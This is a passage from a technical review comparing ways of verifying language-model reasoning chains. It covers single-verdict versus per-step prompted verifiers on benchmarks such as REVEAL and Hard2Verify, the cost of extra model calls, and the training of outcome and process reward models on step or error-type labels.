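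The fact labels create another problem for the single verdict, because a true claim can still count as unsupported. *GRACE* attributes this to the models in REVEAL writing their chains from memory, before the search for evidence.

The pipeline's fact prompt tests whether a passage entails a claim, which matches the label's criterion. The single-verdict prompt doesn't mention support. A model given that prompt may therefore accept a chain containing a true but unsupported claim and get the label wrong, though it could have learned the stricter standard from the worked examples.

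### What else differed between the designs

| Feature | Single verdict | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per chain | 1 | 11 or 12 on average |
| Wording | "The answer is: Correct" or "Incorrect" | A separate question for each kind of error |
| Factual claims | As they stood in the chain | Rewritten to make sense alone |
| Passages | All in one prompt | One at a time, each paired with its step |
| Worked examples | Up to 8, each with a whole chain and its passages | Up to 8 short ones for each question |
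| Written reasoning before the answer | None | None |

The figure for calls comes from REVEAL's counts of steps and passages, and assumes that the model sorts every step correctly. With that many calls, the pipeline used far more computation than the single verdict. A fairer comparison would have repeated the single verdict 11 or 12 times and combined the results.

The single-verdict prompt is ambiguous, because "The answer is: Correct" could describe the reasoning or just the final answer. A model that took it to mean the final answer would accept the running example. This misreading would produce the excessive acceptance that the single verdicts showed. The pipeline's fact prompt, by contrast, used the standard premise and hypothesis layout of entailment datasets, a format the models had probably seen in training.

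The pipeline also had some help with the facts because each claim was already matched with a passage, while the model giving a single verdict had to work out which passage was relevant to each step. The rewriting probably helped the pipeline less. A model that reads the whole chain can usually tell what "the tower" refers to, so rewriting mostly restored information that the pipeline lost by isolating the step.

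Long prompts may have put the single verdict at a further disadvantage. Jacovi and colleagues dropped worked examples when a prompt exceeded a model's limit. Chains have about two factual claims each, and passages average 103 words, so eight single-verdict examples with one passage per claim would contain more than 1,600 words of evidence. The fact prompt would contain half as much evidence and the logic prompt none. The paper doesn't report how many examples were dropped for each model.

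Those examples were also split evenly between sound and unsound chains, whereas only a fifth of REVEAL's chains are sound. This may have biased the single verdict toward accepting chains. The examples for the pipeline's questions were balanced too, but its rule of rejecting a chain for any bad step biased it toward rejection.

Three of the four verifiers, Flan-UL2, Flan-PaLM and GPT-3, also judged some of their own work, since each wrote about a third of the chains. PaLM-2-L wrote none and did by far the best when giving a single verdict. It was also the newest of the four, so its result may simply reflect a stronger model.

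Neither design let the model write out any reasoning before it answered. This matters most for applying the result today, because a model that reasons first can go through the steps one at a time within a single call and so do some of the pipeline's work itself.

The comparison shows only that, with two models from 2022 and 2023, asking separate questions about each step identified chains with unsupported facts better than one particular prompt that asked for an immediate verdict. It cannot show whether the improvement came from separating the steps, naming the kinds of error, matching claims with passages or making more model calls.

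### Later work on REVEAL

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the whole-chain comparison on REVEAL with newer models. Later studies have used only REVEAL's factual claims, usually as one dataset among several. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports the following macro-F1 scores for deciding whether a passage supports a claim from REVEAL.

| Fact checker | Macro-F1 on REVEAL's claims |
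|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.2 |
| o3 | 92.2 |
| AlignScore-large | 92.2 |
| MiniCheck | 91.0 |
| InFi-Checker, Qwen version | 90.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 |

The best score in the original paper was 88.4. AlignScore, a specialised checker from 2023, did as well as o3, which suggests that part of the rise comes from differences in the claims selected or the set-up rather than from progress. These scores do not measure how well a verifier checks logic.

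One later result bears on dividing the work, but only the work of checking a single claim. GauntletScore, the pipeline by Hobbs and Hinson, did no better on REVEAL's claims than the better of two component models that judged each claim as a whole. A third component model scored 91.2 against the pipeline's 91.5 on a sample of 272 claims.

The closest thing to a controlled rerun uses different data. *GRACE* had newer models label the steps of chains that reason over a supplied text. It separately varied whether the model labelled all the steps in one call or each step in its own call, and whether the prompt described the types of error to look for. The scores below are F1 for deciding whether a step is faithful to the text.

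| Model | One call, with error types | One call per step, with error types | One call, without error types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 75.6 | 68.7 |

Describing the error types raised the score by 6 to 9 points. Giving each step its own call lowered Gemma's score by 10 points and raised Qwen's by only one. If REVEAL's models behaved the same way, its pipeline may have benefited more from asking about specific errors than from isolating the steps.

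*GRACE*'s choice of test chains strengthens this result a little. It selected chains on which three model judges had disagreed after each labelled all the steps in one call. Qwen3.5-27B was one of those judges, so the selection probably made the one-call condition harder for that model. But that condition still produced a label for every step, so *GRACE* did not test a single verdict on the whole chain.

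### What a fair rerun would hold fixed

A rerun on REVEAL with current models could start from the single verdict and add one feature of the pipeline at a time:

1. One verdict on the chain, with a clear definition of soundness.
2. The same, with a description of each kind of error.
3. One call that labels every step.
4. One call per step.
5. One call per step and kind of error, first with the model's own sorting and then with the annotators' type labels.

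Every condition would need the same model, the same passages matched to the same steps, the same number of worked examples and the same freedom to reason before answering. Conditions that use less computation should also get extra attempts until their total equals the pipeline's. Otherwise, a gain could come from the extra computation rather than from dividing the task.

The rerun would also have to distinguish better judgement from greater strictness. One way is to tune each design on held-out chains to the same false alarm rate, say 10%, and then compare miss rates on the remaining chains.

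Even then, the 27 chains that failed on logic alone would be too few to compare the designs on invalid inferences, because the measured miss rate would have a margin of error of up to about 19 percentage points. A better test would tell the verifier to assume all the stated facts are true and judge only whether every inference follows. That test could use all 185 chains with an invalid inference, which would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

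## Later comparisons using prompted models

Later studies with newer models have tested parts of the fair comparison that REVEAL lacks. Some change only the instructions for a single call. Others give each step its own call, and one also changes how the model writes its reasoning.

In an early study, *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had language models look for the first mistake in chains on tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. The models either named its location directly, answered yes or no for each step, or reasoned about each step before answering. With more detailed checking, they wrongly reported mistakes in more of the correct chains, a trade-off that newer work does not always reproduce.

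### A label for every step, or only the first error

Hard2Verify provides the most closely controlled comparison. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a verifier cannot succeed by recognising a known answer. The benchmark contains 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 780 steps wrong, and the published percentages imply that 42 solutions had no wrong step.

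Pandit and colleagues gave 23 language models the same solutions with two prompts. Each model received the whole solution in one call with either prompt. With the first-error prompt, the model named the first wrong step or reported that there was none. With the every-step prompt, it wrote a yes or no for each step, and the first step marked "no" counted as its answer.

The every-step prompt raised balanced accuracy for 19 of the 23 models but balanced F1 for only 12. The table gives each result with the first-error prompt, then with the every-step prompt. The every-step figures in the two middle columns are calculated from the paper's other results.

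| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | First error located | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 86% | 63% → 68% | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% → 81% | 53% → 51% | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52% → 90% | 40% → 42% | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| o4-mini | 93% → 98% | 42% → 37% | 57.6 → 53.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88% → 98% | 30% → 20% | 45.2 → 33.6 |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely and find more errors. That explanation fits GPT-5's results, but not the overall pattern. With the every-step prompt, 19 models accepted more of the correct solutions, while only 10 located the first error more often. Gemini's whole gain came from accepting 34 of the 42 correct solutions instead of 22. Seed-OSS-36B also became more willing to accept solutions, but its score fell because it already accepted most of the correct ones and now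 missed more errors.

The wording of the first-error prompt may explain part of this. The instruction to "identify the first incorrect step" suggests that there is one, even though the model may answer that every step is correct.

Hard2Verify derives its whole-solution scores from the step labels and does not compare either prompt with a single verdict on the whole solution. The experiment therefore shows how to ask for step labels, but not whether asking for them works better than asking for one overall judgement.

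GPT-5 rejected 5.7% of the correct steps, and these false alarms tended to cluster together. If they were independent, GPT-5 would accept about 58% of correct solutions of average length (9.3 steps), but it accepted 86%. Many of the false alarms probably occur in faulty solutions, for example on a sound step near a real error, where they don't change the verdict on the solution.

### Accepted errors, longer reasoning and voting

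The weaker verifiers on Hard2Verify accepted nearly every step. All the models in the table below accepted at least 94% of the correct steps, so they differ almost entirely in how many wrong steps they caught.

| Verifier, every-step prompt | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
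| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some of that ability. They also read the explanations given by Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open-weight model, and found that it often accepted claims with incomplete support. For example, it accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out.

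Letting a verifier reason for longer helped considerably. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the balanced F1 for step labels rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. Pandit and colleagues also tried to match the gpt-oss-20B gain by taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 short checks by the same model, but voting made almost no difference.

Their explanation is that a verifier has to work through the steps in order, so one longer check works better than several short ones. An equally good explanation is that most of the short checks missed the same errors. The experiment did not test rejecting a step if any check rejects it, a rule that improved error detection on proofs for Huang and colleagues.

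### Dividing the question within one call

A verifier can also split its task into parts within a single model call. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested this on an evaluation system at the job-search company Indeed. The system checks whether claims written by a language model agree with documents such as résumés and job postings. With a holistic prompt, the model answered yes or no. With the divided prompt, it listed the claims, checked each one against the document and then combined the results.

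With GPT-4.1 mini and about 476 examples per criterion, the divided prompt was more accurate than the holistic prompt on four criteria. Accuracy rose by 10.0 points for judging whether a skill was relevant, by 7.6 points for judging whether an attribution was accurate, and by 2.5 and 0.2 points on two criteria where the holistic prompt already scored about 96%. On two other criteria, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%.

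Qi and colleagues attribute the two losses to outdated labels, because the divided prompt applied stricter standards than the annotators had used. A later review confirmed 67 outdated labels. But the two losses amount to about 105 extra disagreements, so even if all 67 labels came from these criteria, they would explain less than two thirds of them, and the rest may be false alarms.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, controlled the prompts more closely, but the judges checked answers against a reference text, not reasoning chains. Each judge received the same question, reference and answer, and classified the answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

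The study compared four ways of doing this in one call. The judge either listed the answer's claims and checked each against the reference, listed the reference's claims and checked whether the answer covered them, listed both sets of claims, or followed a rubric without listing any. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on 400 answers from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several answers, QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

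| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA | Tokens per call on ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the answer's claims | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 475 |
| Rubric | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 410 |
| List the reference's claims | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 526 |
| List both | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 701 |

On ASQA, the rubric beat checking the answer's claims one by one by 7 to 16 points for all four judges tested. This is because a judge that checks only the answer's claims finds nothing wrong with an incomplete answer if those claims are all true. With this method, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers, compared with 87% when it listed the reference's claims. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, checking the answer's claims did at least as well as the rubric for every judge, and significantly better for two of them.

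The rubric mentioned completeness but the main prompt for listing the answer's claims did not, so Zhang tried a version of that prompt that also asked for completeness. With Claude Opus 4.6, this version still scored 78% on a small sample from ASQA, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric.

Zhang's labels favour listing the reference's claims, because that method performs almost the same check that produced the labels. The complete answers are exact copies of the reference, and the incomplete ones contain half of its answers. When Zhang personally labelled 60 answers, nine labels changed. All nine were for true but incomplete answers, such as one that gave the ratification date of the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. With the new labels, checking the answer's claims beat the rubric for every judge, and listing the reference's claims came last. The lead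 over the rubric was only one or two answers, so the results show how much the ranking depends on the labelling standard but don't establish which method is better.

The same weakness could affect verifiers of reasoning chains. A per-step pipeline checks the steps a chain contains, so it may miss an omitted step, such as the missing case in Claude's proof. To catch that omission, a verifier needs a list of the cases the proof has to cover, much as GraphRail lists what the question requires before examining the reasoning.

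### Separating steps and naming error types

REVEAL's pipeline checked each step in its own calls and asked about specific kinds of error. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, tested these two features separately. They collected 204 competition problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and mathematics graduate students judged whether each solution's reasoning was sound. The solutions averaged five steps.

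The full method, ParaStepVerifier, calls the model once for each step. The model is given the problem and the whole solution but judges only that step. The prompt describes four kinds of error: guessing from examples, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. The table gives the F1 score for detecting flawed solutions.

| Verifier | One call | One call, error types | One call per step | One call per step, error types |
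|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

For three of the four models, describing the error types in a single call helped more than giving each step its own call. *GRACE* found the same for steps that reason over a supplied text. But in the four-model comparison, once the prompt named the error types, separate calls still added 6 to 8 points for three models, though less than one point for Gemini.

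The same caution applies to these scores as to REVEAL's. None of the 31 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems that asked for a final answer had sound reasoning, so a verifier that rejected every solution would get a perfect score on them.

The 56 problems from the OpenMathReasoning dataset are more informative, since 26 of their solutions were flawed and 30 were sound. A verifier that rejected all 56 solutions would get an F1 of 63.4. The scores published for Gemini are enough to work out how many flawed and how many sound solutions it rejected.

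| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flawed solutions caught, of 26 | Sound solutions rejected, of 30 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 16 | 9 | 62.8 |
| One call per step | 16 | 11 | 60.4 |
| One call, error types | 22 | 12 | 73.3 |
| One call per step, error types | 22 | 10 | 75.9 |

Describing the error types helped Gemini catch six more flawed solutions but added three false alarms, so most of the gain came from better judgement rather than greater strictness. Separate calls did not catch any additional flawed solutions. With the error types described, they removed two false alarms, which could easily be chance in a sample this small.

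Guo and colleagues also report that the advantage of separate calls grows with solution length. For solutions of more than nine steps, QwQ-32B's F1 rose from 66.7 to 85.7 when each step had its own call. But judging from its scores, that group seems to contain only a handful of solutions, so the evidence for this trend is weak.

### Separate calls on difficult proofs

The most careful test of separate calls is in the appendix to Barkallah and colleagues' work on pseudo-formalization, which rewrites a proof as modules before checking them. They ran several versions on all 200 Hard2Verify solutions with GPT-5.4 mini and scored each version by how many wrong steps it found and how many of its objections were right. The baseline was one call with the every-step prompt. When a version ran several times, an objection to a step counted if any run raised it.

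| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| One call per original step, with the whole solution visible | Six runs, about 56 calls, to find as many wrong steps as one baseline call |
| One call per original step, with only that step visible | Fewer wrong steps found and more false objections than with the whole solution visible |
| Rewritten proof, checked in one call | Better than the baseline |
| Rewritten proof, one call per module, no final review | Worse than the baseline |
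| Full method without checking the rewrite against the original | Slightly worse than the full method, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Full method | Best overall |

Rewriting the proof helped even when a single model call then checked all of it, while checking the modules separately helped only when a final call reviewed the objections. Giving each step its own call therefore did not explain the method's success.

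However, the scoring rule puts separate calls at a disadvantage. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. Its 780 wrong steps fall in 158 faulty solutions, so 622 of them, or 80%, come after the first error. Many of these may be valid in themselves. A model that judges a single chosen step may therefore accept it, while a model that labels the whole solution in order can mark it wrong because of the earlier error. The final review in the full method can do this too, because it grades all the original steps again. This may be one reason the results were so poor without that review. A fairer test of separate calls would score only the first error.

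Barkallah and colleagues compare their method with the baseline at equal numbers of runs, but one run of the full method takes roughly 22 model calls, against one for the baseline. The full method uses one call to rewrite the proof, about ten to compare the modules with the original, about ten to check them and one for the final review.

Extra computation does not seem to explain the whole gain on harder material. FirstProofGradingBench consists of 16 AI-written attempts at research problems, in which expert referees identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the method found 66% of the errors and one baseline run found 54%, with nearly the same precision. Additional baseline runs found hardly any more errors. However, the gap between 54% and 66% is only about three errors.

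The evaluation also included 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced corrections, with 109 known errors in total. The paper's method found more of these errors than the baseline and made fewer objections that matched no known error. Both methods still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs. The number of false alarms is unknown, since an unmatched objection may point to a real error that the authors never disclosed.

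In theory, the method should help more as proofs get longer. If each module is short and relies on few others, the text needed to check it does not grow with the length of the proof. A single call has to read the whole proof, and language models often become less accurate as their input grows. The method's advantage is clearer on full papers than on olympiad solutions, which fits this argument, but the two also differ in subject, difficulty and labelling.

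### Checking one paragraph at a time

Separate calls look much better in *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On ProcessBench, its verifier checks one paragraph at a time, with all the previously accepted paragraphs as context, and stops at the first one it rejects. The paper compares this with a single call that names the first wrong paragraph. The table covers the olympiad problems, with the single-call result before each arrow.

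| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | First error located | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% → 74.9% | 25.4% → 30.1% | 32.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0% → 79.9% | 22.4% → 55.0% | 35.9 → 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5% → 84.0% | 33.7% → 49.4% | 48.9 → 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% → 64.6% | 30.9% → 57.0% | 46.0 → 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1% → 67.2% | 47.3% → 57.6% | 56.8 → 62.0 |

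All five models located more errors. Four also rejected more correct solutions, with Llama's rejection rate rising from 10% to 35%. On grade-school problems, Llama's gain in errors found and its loss in correct solutions accepted cancelled out, so its balanced F1 was 78.6 with either method.

Fang and colleagues took the single-call scores from the ProcessBench leaderboard instead of rerunning them, so differences in settings may explain part of the gap. The result also conflicts with the tests on Hard2Verify, possibly because ProcessBench counts only the first error, or because these models answer without reasoning at length, whereas GPT-5.4 mini reasons first. Separate calls may make a weaker model do what a reasoning model already does.

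The choice of context also matters. PARC, the method by Mukherjee and colleagues that shows the verifier only the necessary premises, had a balanced F1 of 66.5 on the MATH problems with Qwen2.5-72B. Showing all the earlier paragraphs gave 75.2. The PARC figure comes from Mukherjee and colleagues' reply to reviewers, so the conditions may not match exactly, but the difference suggests that leaving out a relevant premise can do more harm than including irrelevant text.

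Fang and colleagues also built an artificial task that suits separate calls almost perfectly. It starts with a row of four-digit numbers. Each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, and the last row has a single number. Half of the examples contain one sum with a wrong digit. With eight starting numbers, a verifier has 28 additions to check, and it can check each one without seeing the others.

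| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 numbers, 1 addition | 4 numbers, 6 additions | 6 numbers, 15 additions | 8 numbers, 28 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| One call per addition | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

The scores are balanced F1. In the single call, the model appeared to check every addition but still missed errors. Separate calls stayed accurate because false alarms were rare. A score of 98.1 over 28 additions implies a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per addition. Few steps in ordinary reasoning are this easy to check. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the score for separate calls fell from 97.1 to 70.7 as the number of additions grew.

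### Replacing parts of the verifier with programs

VERA, which audits explanations of security bugs, changes the most things at once, because it combines a structured record of the reasoning with eight checks, mostly programs, for eight kinds of error. VERA exposed 87% of the errors missed by a model judge, but this figure treats VERA's own findings as the correct answer, so it measures disagreement between the two systems more than accuracy.

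One of the baselines tests the effect of naming error types more cleanly. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same free-form explanations twice, once as a whole and once with the eight kinds of error listed. With the list, it flagged 76% of explanations for leaving out a relevant operation, up from 10%, and 29% for an error about which variables matter, up from 4%. There are no human labels for checking which of the new objections were right. The two versions disagreed about whether there was any error in 58% of the explanations, so describing the types of error can drastically change how strict a judge is.

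In a further test with known answers, Hu and colleagues planted errors in otherwise acceptable records and compared VERA with language models that performed the same eight checks on the same records. The table gives the range of detection rates across five classes of bug. It excludes the two checks for which VERA itself relies on a language model and the check for unreachable code.

| Planted error | VERA's programs | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large |
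|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to an undeclared path | 100% | 68–75% | 99–100% |
| Wrong change of state | 100% | 0–50% | 100% |
| Verdict conflicts with the analysis | 100% | 86–100% | 89–100% |
| Missing or added operation in the trace | 59–71% | 10–44% | 94–100% |
| Wrong list of variables or operations | 53–68% | 53–75% | 98–100% |

The programs had false alarm rates of at most 5%. GPT-4.1 missed many errors that a program can find. But Mistral Large caught nearly all the errors in the last two rows, with false alarm rates of 2% or less, while VERA missed about a third or more of them. On undeclared paths and conflicting verdicts, Mistral's false alarm rates were between 9% and 26%. Whether a program or a model is the better choice therefore depends on both the check and the model.

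Neither approach reliably detected errors in the meaning of the text. With GPT-4.1, VERA caught only 20% to 47% of the planted assumptions that the code did not support. Programs can handle the parts of a pipeline that have exact rules, but the language model still has to judge whether an assumption is justified.

### What the extra calls cost

If every step gets a separate call for each kind of error and each source passage, the number of calls is

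calls = steps × error types × passages.

A chain of 20 steps with three error types and three passages per step takes 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 calls if every combination is checked separately. A pipeline can avoid many of them because only factual claims need passages. If 12 steps are factual claims and 8 are inferences, the pipeline uses 72 calls: 20 to sort the steps, 12 × 3 = 36 to compare the factual claims with passages, and 8 × 2 = 16 to check each inference for validity and for contradictions with earlier steps.

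The number of calls is only a rough guide to the price, which depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Suppose the question has 200 tokens and each of the 20 steps has 100. A single call on the whole chain reads 2,200 tokens. If each step gets its own call containing the question, the earlier steps and the step itself, the 20 calls read 25,000 tokens, about 11 times as many. Because later calls repeat more of the chain, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the number of tokens read. Showing at most two earlier steps in each call would reduce the total to under 10,000 tokens, but the verifier would first have to identify the right two.

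Checking each step of a short chain costs less than one would expect from the number of calls. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, solutions averaged five steps, and ParaStepVerifier cost about 2.6 times as much as a single verdict with each of the four models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the price for all 204 solutions rose from $0.37 to $0.97. Because the calls ran in parallel, total times were only 13% to 54% longer than for single verdicts.

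Extra calls pay when the errors they prevent cost more than the calls and any added false alarms:

share of faulty chains × reduction in miss rate × cost of a missed error > price of the extra calls + share of sound chains × increase in false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

With Gemini on the 56 OpenMathReasoning solutions, the benefit of the full pipeline depends on the baseline. Compared with a plain single verdict, it caught six more flawed solutions and rejected one more sound one, for about 16 cents extra. That is well worth the money if someone would otherwise have to find those errors by hand. But a single call that described the error types also caught the six, at close to the original price. Compared with that call, the pipeline's separate calls only avoided two false alarms. They would still be worth the extra money if reviewing a wrongly rejected solution takes a person several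 minutes, provided that the difference isn't just chance.

A cheap model called many times can also match an expensive model called once. Gemini 2.0 Flash with ParaStepVerifier scored 83.4 on the full set for $0.97, while a single verdict from Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 for $9.32. The study did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro with the error types described, which might have raised its score at little extra cost.

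Another way to save money is to use the full pipeline only for doubtful cases. *VERDI* estimates how far to trust a single verdict from its explanation, for example by checking how many of the intermediate conclusions agree with the verdict and whether the quoted evidence appears in the source. On three of Indeed's criteria, Qi and colleagues flagged 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts this way, and these included 71% to 88% of the model's errors. If a pipeline of 12 calls rechecked only the most doubtful 20% of chains, the average would be 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.4 calls per chain. At these detection rates, between 12% and 29% of the wrong verdicts would not be rechecked.

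## Training verifiers on step labels, error types or final outcomes

Unlike a prompted verifier, which relies on the wording of its prompt, a trained verifier learns what counts as correct from labels. The labels may record whether each step is correct, what kind of error a step contains, or only whether the final answer is right. Step labels carry more information than final-answer labels, but verifiers trained on step labels do not always score higher, partly because most studies test trained verifiers on final answers.

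### The loss for each kind of model

An outcome reward model reads the question and the whole chain and outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the final answer is right. The label y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

outcome loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite value.

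A process reward model outputs a probability p_t for each step t, and training averages the same loss over the steps. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee and colleagues follow the usual practice of stopping at the first wrong step:

process loss = average over t = 1, …, k of −[z_t log p_t + (1 − z_t) log(1 − p_t)].

Here z_t is the label of step t, and k is the first wrong step, or the last step if none is wrong.

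The chain about the two monuments reaches the right final answer, so an outcome model has a loss of 0.11 if it gives the chain a score of 0.9, and 1.61 if it gives a score of 0.2. Training therefore pushes the outcome model to give this unsound chain a high score. The process model learns that step 1 is correct and that step 2, with its false date, is wrong. But training stops at step 2, so the model learns nothing from the invalid inference in step 3.

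Liu and colleagues describe two other losses for outcome models. When people have ranked pairs of answers, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the preferred answer's score, r₂ is the other answer's score, and σ turns the difference into a probability. When people have given numerical ratings, training minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the rating.

Generative verifiers write out a check before giving a verdict. They learn by imitating example checks, and the loss is the average negative log probability they assign to the words of each example. Developers usually have a strong model write the examples and keep only those whose verdicts match the known labels, a procedure called consensus filtering.

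### Where step labels come from

PRM800K is the best-known set of human step labels. To create it, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be valid but unhelpful. To save effort, they mostly chose solutions that their current verifier rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since each contained an error the verifier had missed. In a simulation, labelling solutions selected this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

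A cheaper method has a model continue the solution many times from a given step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. This label measures the step's value rather than its correctness, so the invalid inference in step 3 of the running example would get a label close to 1.

Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute. OmegaPRM, one of the methods Liu and colleagues describe, uses binary search to find the first error, so a 16-step solution needs about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) avoid most of the sampling by using the model's own probabilities to measure how strongly a step favours the right answer over plausible wrong ones. This cut labelling time by 84% and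 the number of generated tokens by 98%, but the labels still measure a step's value.

Another model can label the steps directly. Lee and colleagues used labels from Llama 3.1 70B for chains in 14 subjects. The labelling prompt included the reference answer and asked for the first "bad" step, which could be false, off topic or merely hard to verify. Such labels therefore reflect more than whether a step is sound. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions taking labels from formal verification tools instead.

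The source of the labels greatly affects how well a verifier finds errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists two verifiers based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on sampled continuations scores 28.9 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K scores 56.5. But human labels are not essential, since a 72-billion-parameter verifier trained on a combination of sampled continuations and a stronger model's judgements scores 78.3, though its size also helps.

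### The 2023 result for step labels

Lightman and colleagues trained an outcome model and a process model from GPT-4 and used each to select one of many solutions to the same problem. The process model scored a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, and its highest-scoring solutions were correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question, accuracy was 72.9% with the process model, 63.8% with the outcome model, and 61.3% when selecting the most common answer.

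The two models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. These were all trained on the same solutions, and the large process model replaced human annotators. Step labels gave better results than a single label for the whole solution at every amount of training data. The single label worked better when it came from the large process model than from checking the final answer.

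This comparison isolates the value of knowing where an error is, because a single label from the large model already shows that a solution has a mistake, and step labels add its location. However, the comparison tested only whether the chosen solution had the right final answer, so it did not measure how often each verifier rejected faulty reasoning that led to a right answer.

### Predicting the type of error first

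If the location of an error helps, its type might help too. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, tested this with PathFinder-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that judges each step in two passes:

1. Given the question and the chain so far, it predicts whether the step has a mathematical error and whether it has a consistency error, meaning a conflict with the question, the earlier steps or an established constraint.
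2. With those two predictions added to its input, it predicts whether the step is correct. The probability of "correct" is the step's score.

The model predicts the two error labels at the same time, so neither can influence the other. The loss is the cross-entropy on the labels alone.

Pala and colleagues trained PathFinder-PRM on about 400,000 examples, of which 345,000 came from PRM800K and the rest from solutions by a weaker model, Mistral-7B. PRM800K does not record types of error, so they had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, assign them to the steps that people had marked negative. They discarded cases where it found no error. They instructed it to choose a single category whenever possible, so a step with more than one kind of error would often get only one label.

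PathFinder-PRM's final "correct" label also covers usefulness. A neutral step from PRM800K is labeled as free of both types of error but not as correct. The model therefore learns to give some valid steps low scores, and a test of soundness would count those scores as false alarms.

Pala and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler versions, one that predicts a single merged error label in the first pass and one that skips the first pass. PRMBench tests verifiers on nine aspects of step quality. In guided search, the verifier repeatedly picks the best of eight candidate steps while another model solves a problem.

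| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then correctness | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| Merged error label, then correctness | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Correctness only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

### How much error types contribute

The ProcessBench result is the best evidence for separating error types, because the full model beat the merged version on all four parts of the benchmark, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. However, the merged version scored slightly lower than the version with no first pass, which is strange if looking for errors first is useful. This may just reflect variation between training runs. Pala and colleagues list one random seed and report no repeated runs or error bars, so the size of that variation is unknown.

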